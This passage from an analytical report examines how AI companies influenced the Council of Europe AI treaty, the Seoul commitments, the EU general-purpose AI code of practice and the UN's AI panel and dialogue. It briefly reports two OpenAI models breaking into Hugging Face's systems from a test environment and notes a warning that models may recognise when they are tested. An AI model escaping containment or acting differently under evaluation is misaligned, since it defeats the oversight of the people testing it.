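Civil society groups needed more changes to the text than companies did, and they had some success. Hoxtell credits them with helping to secure Article 16, which requires governments to "identify, assess, prevent and mitigate" the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessments must consider actual and potential effects. The Council of Europe has since published HUDERIA, a voluntary method for these assessments.

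A civil society representative credited civil society groups with Article 16, but had an interest in doing so. A government negotiator separately told Hoxtell that civil society's arguments had influenced governments' positions and the wording of the treaty and its explanatory report. This is stronger evidence because the negotiator had less reason to exaggerate. But the Council of Europe's ministers had already asked the preparatory committee in September 2020 to look at human rights impact assessments, so civil society groups probably helped to keep the requirement in the treaty rather than introducing it.

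They also obtained a qualification to the national security exclusion. Article 3 states an understanding that national security activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. This gives critics something to cite, but it adds little legal protection because international law already bound governments. With the EU's open support, civil society groups secured language on environmental assessments in the non-binding explanatory report.

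The treaty also lost several provisions during drafting. Ævarsdóttir notes that versions from January and December 2023 contained an article on health and the environment and a reference to human review of AI decisions. Earlier versions also had an article protecting whistleblowers. None of these appeared in the text that the committee approved in March 2024. An obligation to ban or otherwise limit unacceptable uses of AI became a duty to "assess the need" for such measures, with each government deciding what was unacceptable. Ævarsdóttir doesn't say who asked for these changes, so they are not evidence of industry influence, but they would be worth investigating for it.

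Her report proposed 11 amendments, including a narrower exception for national security and a stronger clause on bans. A month later, the Council of Europe adopted the treaty with the exclusions for national security and defence and the weaker wording on bans.

Civil society's main achievement, Article 16, is also subject to the choice in Article 3. It is in Chapter V, one of the chapters that a government can decide not to apply to private companies. In a country that takes other measures instead, an AI developer selling only to private customers might never have to carry out the assessment that Article 16 describes.

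### Who has joined

The treaty was not yet in force in October 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026.

The EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Its 27 countries are members, but they do not plan to ratify separately. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) explains that only the EU should become a party, since the treaty covers matters on which EU law already gives it sole authority. The three must therefore come from the Council of Europe's 19 other members, 15 of which have signed. However, if the EU cannot get the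 27 votes it wants in the treaty's Conference of the Parties, the decision says the Commission should propose letting the member states join too.

Only three signatories have declared how they will treat private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's main obligations to them. The EU will do the same for companies that sell or use AI systems in its territory, but only through the AI Act and other EU laws. Ukraine has chosen to take other appropriate measures instead. The database records no declaration from the United States, Canada, Japan or the UK, the countries that had argued hardest for flexibility.

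The United States signed in September 2024, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump. If it does not ratify, the other governments will have weakened the treaty's coverage of companies partly to attract a country that is not bound by it. They cannot easily reverse the concession, because other signatories can also choose how to cover companies.

A company that wants to change how the treaty affects it in Europe now has more reason to lobby over the AI Act than over the treaty. But industry will have another chance to influence the treaty through the Conference of the Parties, which will be able to consider amendments and recommend how governments should interpret the text. The Conference is also supposed to cooperate with "relevant stakeholders", which the draft explanatory report says should include industry representatives. The parties must adopt the Conference's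 rules of procedure within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so they could still require companies to disclose their interests or publish their submissions.

In October 2026 the Council of Europe signed an agreement with Microsoft, one of the companies that observed the talks, to cooperate on promoting human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). Under the tobacco treaty's guidelines, governments should refuse partnerships of this kind with the tobacco industry. The agreement came too late to have affected the AI treaty's wording, but it gives Microsoft a formal relationship with the organisation before the parties have decided what access companies should have.

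## Company safety practices in government-backed AI commitments

In the Council of Europe talks, technology companies commented on a text that governments were writing. AI developers contributed more to several other AI safety texts, because governments and their experts based those texts on a method that some developers already used. A company that supplies the content of a norm this way may have little need to lobby over it later.

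AI developers signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, tested a questionnaire based on the G7's code of conduct before its launch, and commented on drafts of the EU's code of practice before deciding whether to sign it. They did not take part as observers, and none of these texts came from a treaty negotiation.

### The developers' own frameworks

In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework. Each document sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous.

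Suppose a developer worries that a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. The developer decides in advance what level of ability would be dangerous, called a capability threshold, and tests its models against it. As a model approaches the threshold, the developer adds protections, such as filters on the model's answers and better security against theft. If the protections are not good enough, the developer is supposed to stop.

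METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares several of these documents and finds thresholds, tests, protections and conditions for halting in each. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had promoted the approach and advised Anthropic under its earlier name, ARC Evals, so the idea did not come only from companies.

The frameworks leave the developer a lot of discretion. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reports in its comparison *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) that OpenAI describes its "High" and "Critical" thresholds in qualitative terms. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It shared its list of worrying chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities only with selected organisations.

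This discretion creates a conflict of interest, because a company that crosses its own threshold may have to delay a product. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Samsung, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to include thresholds for severe risks and explain how the company would stay below them.

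It is not clear who drafted the commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced in a UK government press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, that they had "secured" the companies' agreement. But the Korean science minister, Lee Jong Ho, said in the same release that companies had established the commitments in collaboration with the two governments. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said that the commitments would promote safety practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year".

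Makanju's statement shows that OpenAI recognised its own practice in the commitments. It is not an admission like the one Shell's adviser made about the Paris Agreement, because Makanju did not claim that OpenAI had written the text. A company that already had a framework could make most of the promise with little extra work, while its competitors still had to write one.

A day later, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies had already promised to set their own thresholds. Their commitments called for "input from trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", but let each company choose its thresholds.

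The commitments had no penalty for companies that broke them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reported that 20 organisations had signed by early 2025, and that speakers at the Paris summit emphasised AI's benefits over its risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from Z.ai, which had signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai.

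### The G7 code and the OECD questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, published its Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, before the Seoul summit. The code calls on developers to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The UK government described the Seoul commitments as building on this code, but the code does not include setting thresholds, so that idea must have come from elsewhere, most likely from the developers' frameworks and the researchers who had promoted them.

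Other wording did pass through the Hiroshima code. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would publicly report their systems' "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The code and the Seoul commitments contain almost the same phrase. It is distinctive enough to show that drafters copied from earlier texts, but a company may not have written it first, because the White House negotiated the original promise.

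The OECD later turned the G7 code into a questionnaire. Companies tried it out in 2024, and the OECD launched it in February 2025. Developers answer voluntarily, and the OECD publishes their answers. Companies in a pilot can point out unclear or impractical questions, but they can also complain about questions that would embarrass them. Researchers could look for this kind of influence by comparing the pilot and final versions and asking the OECD about any questions it changed or dropped.

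Companies also endorsed these texts afterwards. In a pledge of 22 May 2024, businesses at the Seoul summit recognised both the Hiroshima code and the previous day's commitments (reproduced in The World and Japan Database, 2024).

### How experts wrote the EU code

The EU's code of practice has much more legal weight because it helps companies comply with a binding law, the AI Act. Under the Act, companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms such as a major cyberattack. The code's safety chapter explains how they can do this. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply.

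The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts in September 2024 to write the code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) lists nine of them as chairs and vice-chairs of the groups behind the safety chapter. One was Markus Anderljung, who had already studied the developers' approach. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared capability thresholds with limits on the risk itself, such as a maximum probability that criminals use a model to cause a certain amount of damage. They considered limits on risk more principled.

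The AI Act also allowed earlier voluntary texts to influence the code, because it required the experts to take "international approaches" into account. The main idea is recognisable in three of the four texts.

| Text | Who wrote it | Developers' role | Thresholds | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' frameworks, from 2023 | The companies, some with outside advice | Authors | "High" and "Critical" capabilities (OpenAI) | If protections are "insufficient to manage the risks" (METR's summary) |
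| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 governments | Pilot participants for the OECD questionnaire | None | No rule tied to a threshold |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies with the UK and South Korea | Signatories | Severe risks that "would be deemed intolerable" | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" |
| EU safety chapter, July 2025 | Experts appointed by the Commission | Consulted, then signatories | "systemic risk tiers" that "are measurable" | "will only proceed" if risks are "determined to be acceptable" |

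A less prominent clause suggests that the EU's experts drew on the Seoul text in particular. In Seoul, companies agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" were involved in assessing their models and frameworks. The EU code requires them to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed with a model. Both clauses let a company answer that outsiders have no role.

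The EU code is also more demanding than the texts it resembles. For each of four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), a company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one its model has not reached. It must estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, add a safety margin and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must add protections and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It must also send a report to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that developers had typically only compared test results with capability thresholds, without estimating the actual risk.

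The company still decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that defining the tiers in advance stops a company from relaxing its standards just before a release. That is only partly true, because a company can update its framework at any time. It then has to record how and why it made the change and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

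### Separate meetings for model providers

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025. About 1,000 people took part by answering surveys and attending online meetings. Companies that provide general-purpose models were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations could attend only the general meetings. Their members had to submit questions beforehand through an online platform, could not unmute themselves, and could react to speakers only with emojis. Sources told the investigators that the other participants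 never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but a company that can talk directly to the drafters doesn't need many allies in large online meetings.

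The European Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had been able to take part "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), in which the chairs say they will gather feedback through a survey, working group meetings and "provider workshops".

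There was a reasonable case for separate workshops, since the chairs needed to know whether companies could carry out the proposed tests. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The Commission included civil society, which the AI Act did not require, and gave providers direct access. But the need for technical advice does not explain why the other participants could not see the minutes.

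Shortly before publication, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious allegation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, writing that the Commission had given leading American companies exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission and may have been well informed. But both were arguing for a strong code, and they did not say how they knew.

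Campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Microsoft had given one of them, Wavestone, a partner award in 2024. Another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments for the expert drafters. A biased summary could have affected what the drafters read, but the campaigners did not provide an example of one.

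### What changed between drafts

Industry influence is clearest in the treatment of discrimination. The second draft required every provider of an advanced model to assess the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Google and Microsoft argued for making this assessment optional, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they used identical wording. The third draft made it optional.

The sequence is consistent with successful lobbying, but the identical wording proves only that the two companies coordinated. They sent these papers to EU member states, whose representatives had to approve the code, so the experts who drafted it may never have seen them. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters' stated reason was that a developer cannot know every use of a general-purpose model, so the businesses that build products on it should be responsible for uses that violate human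 rights. But the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the AI Act itself gives discrimination as an example of the risks these models pose.

The final text partly reversed the change. Discrimination is still not one of the four risks that every provider must assess. But providers must now compile a list of other possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination and risks to privacy and democratic processes. A provider can still leave discrimination out if it concludes that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models.

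The industry gained an exemption from external testing in the third draft but lost it in the final text. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, complained that the draft let companies avoid outside evaluation if they had enough expertise of their own. The final text requires a company to bring in independent evaluators unless its model is about as safe as one that has already been assessed, or it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Disruptive Competition Project, a blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, had objected to compulsory external assessments because EU lawmakers rejected them when negotiating the AI Act. It had also criticised the detailed rules on evaluation teams. The final text kept those rules too, including guidance that evaluators should normally get at least 20 business days for their tests.

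The number of safety commitments in the code also fell, from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final version. This is weak evidence of dilution because the experts could have merged commitments without dropping their content. But the law firm Paul, Weiss also found that the final version has less detail on risk frameworks and relies more on general principles (*EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*).

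Brando Benifei helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, he says that model providers "obtained important concessions" and that members of parliament secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

The developers did not always agree with one another. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and was invited to the provider workshops, complained in its *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft had weakened transparency. The industry as a whole seems to have cared less about safety than about copyright. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

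### Who signed and who refused

The developers' main threat was refusing to sign the code. The Commission wanted the big American companies to sign, and a missing signature would have looked like a failure. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". The US government also supported the companies. In April 2025 the Commission confirmed that it had received a letter from the US mission to the EU criticising the code.

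The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Zhipu.ai are not on the list, although both had signed the Seoul commitments.

Meta had announced in February 2025, before the experts published the third draft, that it would not sign the code. It must still comply with the AI Act. Nemitz and Oueslati explain that a company that does not sign must show that its own methods are equally effective, which takes more work than following the code. Refusing also puts a company at a disadvantage later, because the signatories discuss how to apply the code in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, and they are the companies that the AI Office will invite to sign any update.

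Threatening to refuse therefore probably gave companies more influence than refusing did. Further concessions were unlikely to win Meta back once it had refused, but the European Commission still had a reason to keep Google, which had cast doubt on its own participation. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission was in a stronger position than it seemed to think, because it could have made the code the official way to assess compliance without the companies' signatures. The companies still have some leverage, since the Commission's *General FAQ* says that a signatory may withdraw at any time.

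### Did developers steer the norm?

The similarity between the official texts and the developers' frameworks has two main explanations. Developers may have steered governments towards an approach that suited them, or the drafters may have needed a working method and only the developers had one.

The second explanation accounts better for the basic method of thresholds, tests, protections and a rule for stopping. METR and academic researchers also supported this method, and the experts who wrote the EU code had to consider international approaches. These experts also added requirements that the industry had opposed. If developers had controlled the text, they would probably have kept the third draft's exemption from outside evaluation.

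Developers' safety practices had not really been tested by the time of the Seoul summit. The first frameworks were less than a year old, and nobody knew whether a company would hold back a profitable model. Ideas also came from outside the companies. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which experts rated possible safety measures. Depending on the type of risk, between 70% and 91% agreed that reporting incidents and security threats would be effective, and 98% thought it was feasible. The EU code includes a commitment on incident reporting.

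The first explanation fits discrimination better, where the third draft moved toward what two companies had requested. The evidence for it would be stronger if the chairs had written in their notes that they changed their minds after hearing from the companies.

The clause that probably matters most to developers lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, and neither explanation fully accounts for it. The experts may have left the decision to companies because scientists had not agreed on a common limit, or because fewer companies would have signed if there had been one. Governments had promised in Seoul to develop shared thresholds, and if they had done so, the EU's experts would have had an official alternative to copy.

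The minutes of the provider workshops could help settle whether companies steered the result. If an early proposal contained a common limit and the experts dropped it after companies objected, that would be good evidence that they did. If nobody proposed one, the developers had a subtler influence, through supplying the method that everyone started from, which already left the choice of limit to them.

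### Enforcement and revision

Companies had to comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In June 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The rules on general-purpose models were not delayed.

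On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict market access and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days earlier, OpenAI had published an account of how its practices matched the GPAI Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

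The regulator still depends heavily on what companies tell it, as the UN's new AI panel does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports that Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

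The code's text has not changed since July 2025. The AI Office must review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027. Until then, influence over the code will mostly be over how it is interpreted. Companies have a say in this through the taskforce, but others also give advice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) uses practices from other safety-critical industries to explain who inside a company should be responsible for risk.

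A member of the European Parliament complained that the code exempts providers from some of the energy-use reporting that the AI Act requires. The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to justify this view. If the Commission is right, officials can accept or reject the experts' draft but cannot change individual clauses, so whoever influences the draft has an unusually strong position.

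Companies have begun to take wording from the EU code. METR (2025) published a template for a company safety framework that draws mainly on the code's safety chapter. The code's next reviewers will therefore find many companies whose practice already matches it, but they should not treat this as independent evidence that its requirements are sound.

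## Developers and the UN's AI panel and dialogue

Governments can now turn to the United Nations for evidence about AI from outside the companies that develop it. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The resolution created two bodies, neither of which can make rules: a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the research on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others discuss AI.

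The UN's AI panel includes people who work for AI developers, but they serve as individuals. Companies can take part openly in the Dialogue, but governments had no text to negotiate at its first session in July 2026.

### What the resolution requires

Under the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), panel members serve three-year terms "in their personal capacity", so a Google employee speaks as a scientist and does not represent Google. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may have "the same nationality or affiliation", and UN employees are ineligible.

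The limit on affiliations restricts individual companies but not the industry as a whole. Google could have had at most two seats, but 20 companies with two people each could in principle have filled the panel.

The main safeguard is a disclosure rule. Candidates must give "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", whether financial, professional or personal, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution doesn't specify who examines the disclosures, whether the UN must publish them, or when a member must withdraw from work on a subject.

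Governments tightened these rules during the negotiations. The June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts. It did not limit affiliations or ask for donations to the panel to be public. The final text requires disclosure, limits affiliations and requires donations to be public. However, the draft covered a broader range of conflicts, including "actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". Under the final wording, it is less clear that scientists must declare a potential conflict, such as hoping to join an AI company next year.

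In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who had negotiated at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, reports that governments widely agreed on protecting the panel from big technology companies. They disagreed about their own role. Developing countries wanted more say over nominations and guidance, which wealthy countries opposed. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel's leaders to write its rules of procedure. In the UN-backed panels on climate and biodiversity, a meeting of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. The AI panel may therefore have to decide how strictly to police its own members.

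### Members with industry ties

The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that five of the 40 work for large companies.

| Member | Employer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Research director |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Leads the AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Chief scientist (also a Stanford professor) |
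| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank | Managing director of Human-Centric AI |

Seven more have founded or run businesses, including a news company. Román Orús, for example, co-founded Multiverse Computing, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business but now directs a Chinese research laboratory. No biography lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped write the EU's code of practice, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

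The true number of members with industry ties may be higher, because short biographies do not list shares, consulting fees or research grants. Panel posts are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, so members depend on their usual employers for income.

The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the panel's members as "independent of any government, company, or institution" in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). This accurately describes their formal status. Each member has promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source, so Meta is not allowed to tell its research director what to write. But a person whose salary and career depend on a company may favour its interests without being told to.

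At least one government publicly raised a conflict of interest. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, Ukraine abstained and objected to the Russian nominee's links to a leading state-owned bank, as UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports. Ukraine relied on "available information", much as Uganda had relied on hearsay about Interpol's tobacco money. Ukraine's objection did not succeed, although the one about Interpol had.

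More than 2,600 people applied, so the UN was not short of candidates from outside the companies. It could still have wanted members with experience of how developers build and test models. The panel could also get this knowledge by consulting company scientists as outside experts, which the resolution allows it to do "informally". However, the disclosure rule covers only candidates and members, so the public might know even less about the role of company employees who advised the panel from outside.

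### What the panel wrote about developers

The panel first met in March 2026 and finished its first report in three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contains much that developers would not have chosen to publish. The panel warned that companies largely design the safety tests used to evaluate them, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. It concluded that without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It also said that private companies had produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that this concentration could lead to "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its regulators.

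Other passages are closer to what developers might want. The panel called platforms for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical", and suggested that the UN could host one permanently. It also listed voluntary company commitments and binding law as parts of a balanced approach to governance. But governments already meet developers at AI summits and accept voluntary commitments from them, so these passages are weak evidence that the members from industry influenced the report.

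The panel's mandate also limits what its criticism can achieve. Its reports must be "non-prescriptive", so they can inform governments but not tell them what to do. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. The panel can therefore point out that nobody outside a company checks that company's risk thresholds, but it leaves governments to decide whether outside checks are needed.

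### Is the panel independent?

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the panel had not shown it was independent, though they stressed that they had no evidence that any interest had captured it. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

Their complaint about money is correct. The report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as providing "financial and in-kind contributions", but does not give amounts, separate cash from other help or mention any conditions. Readers cannot tell how much of the work was paid for by the Omidyar fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The resolution calls for contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". Naming the donors may satisfy this, although a stricter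 reading would include the amounts too. No AI developer is among the named donors, but the resolution invites private-sector donations, so one could contribute later.

The critics are also right about the members' interests. The report has only a general statement on independence. The UN's *FAQ* cites the duty to disclose as a safeguard, but the declarations do not appear there or with the members' biographies. The panel does not appear to have since published a conflict-of-interest policy or a reply to the criticism.

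The third complaint is that the panel relied on developers' evidence while warning about their self-assessment. The references partly support this. The panel cites two Anthropic documents for its statement that developers' risk thresholds lack external verification. It cites one of them again, along with a Mozilla post, when it warns that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, could threaten national infrastructure. Anthropic does not release its own models this way, so it has a commercial interest in that argument. The warning may still be correct, but the panel should have pointed out where it came from.

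The report's best-known figures come from research organisations rather than directly from developers. Work by the non-profit METR is the basis for the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, and most of the benchmark scores come from the research group Epoch AI. Tucker and colleagues call some of the evidence "developer-adjacent", which fairly describes METR because it once advised Anthropic on its safety policy. Even so, METR's work is different from a company grading its own model. The panel also warned that models may have memorised test answers and may recognise when someone is testing them, but it did not explain how it weighed evidence from sources with something to gain.

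Another objection, from Tucker and colleagues, is that the panel put advanced AI and catastrophic risk first, covered existing harms much more thinly, and so reflected the research interests of its most prominent members. This is harder to sustain, because only two of the eight sections in the panel's main review of the evidence concentrate on testing and controlling advanced systems. The others cover market concentration, neglected languages, unequal capacity, the conditions that make AI useful, disinformation and human rights. Still, the panel cited the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first author is Bengio, for several of its central claims, including the one about developer goodwill.

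Tucker and colleagues were also unsure whether governments could alter the panel's findings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed an advisory council that could revise the wording by a two-thirds majority, to encourage political support. According to the UN's FAQ, however, the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". This closes off one form of the home-government route for AI developers, who cannot ask a friendly government to object to a sentence in the report, as an oil company could with the climate panel's summary, which governments approve line by line.

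### How other scientific bodies disclose interests

Tucker and colleagues compare the AI panel with three older bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database. WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and members of the expert committees that advise Codex must declare theirs too. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

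Tucker and colleagues recommend that the AI panel publish members' declarations of interests and have a committee review them, with rules on when members must withdraw from a subject. If declarations are public, a journalist can notice that the person who wrote a passage has shares in a company that would benefit from it. A committee can prevent the problem by asking someone else to write the passage, even if the public never learns why.

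The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) also covers more people than the AI panel's rules do. It applies to authors, editors and leaders, and to the professional staff of the units that support the authors. Three people at the United Nations University and nine rapporteurs at UN bodies helped the AI panel with drafting. None of them represented a company, so the narrower coverage matters more for any outside experts the panel consults.

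The preliminary report shows why these rules would be useful. Its box on the benefits and risks of open-source AI lists Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat among the models that shaped the field, and people from all three companies sit on the panel. The box also names many competitors and warns that powerful open models are hard to control, so it does not read like advertising. But outsiders cannot find out whether the members from these companies helped write it. With a published policy, the panel could say that they had withdrawn, or that it had decided they did not need to.

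### Companies at the Geneva Dialogue

The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* lists the private sector among those who could attend, along with governments, international organisations, academics and civil society. Non-governmental participants had to obtain accreditation and register, and nobody could attend purely as an individual. Digital Watch mentions no test for conflicts of interest.

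Estimates of attendance differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. Neither gives the number of companies. On the first morning, governments had two hours for their high-level session and other participants had one hour, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

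Consultations had begun six months earlier and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that civil society sent the largest share and that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. At Codex, by contrast, industry observers far outnumbered their critics. Only governments gave first place to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop the skills, computing power and institutions they need. Most other groups ranked safety first.

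The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which had also followed the Council of Europe talks, coordinated *Joint business statement calls for enabling policy frameworks* (2026), the clearest record of what companies wanted. The statement calls on governments to invest in data centres, networks and skills, to allow data to cross borders, and to put public-private partnerships "at the centre" of efforts to spread AI. It also calls for regulation that is "risk-based, proportionate, technology-neutral", with "market-driven standards", and for legal duties to fall on whoever is best placed to manage a given risk. This could move some responsibility from AI developers to the businesses that use their models.

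The Dialogue's two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary afterwards. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI has great promise if its opportunities are weighed against its risks and countries build capacity.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment.
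- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, so countries need to cooperate and make their approaches "inclusive and interoperable".

Parts of this resemble the business statement. The ICC wrote that "access to technology alone is not enough", and the co-chairs wanted "capacity, not access alone". Both also asked for investment and interoperable rules. But the resolution had already put interoperability and capacity gaps on the agenda in 2025, and days before the session the scientific panel had made the same point about access. Governments that ranked capacity-building first therefore did not need companies to suggest it.

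The co-chairs' four areas do not include the more distinctive business requests, which were on data flows, market-driven standards and the division of legal duties. The business statement has no equivalent to the human rights point. So there is little sign that companies changed the co-chairs' conclusions.

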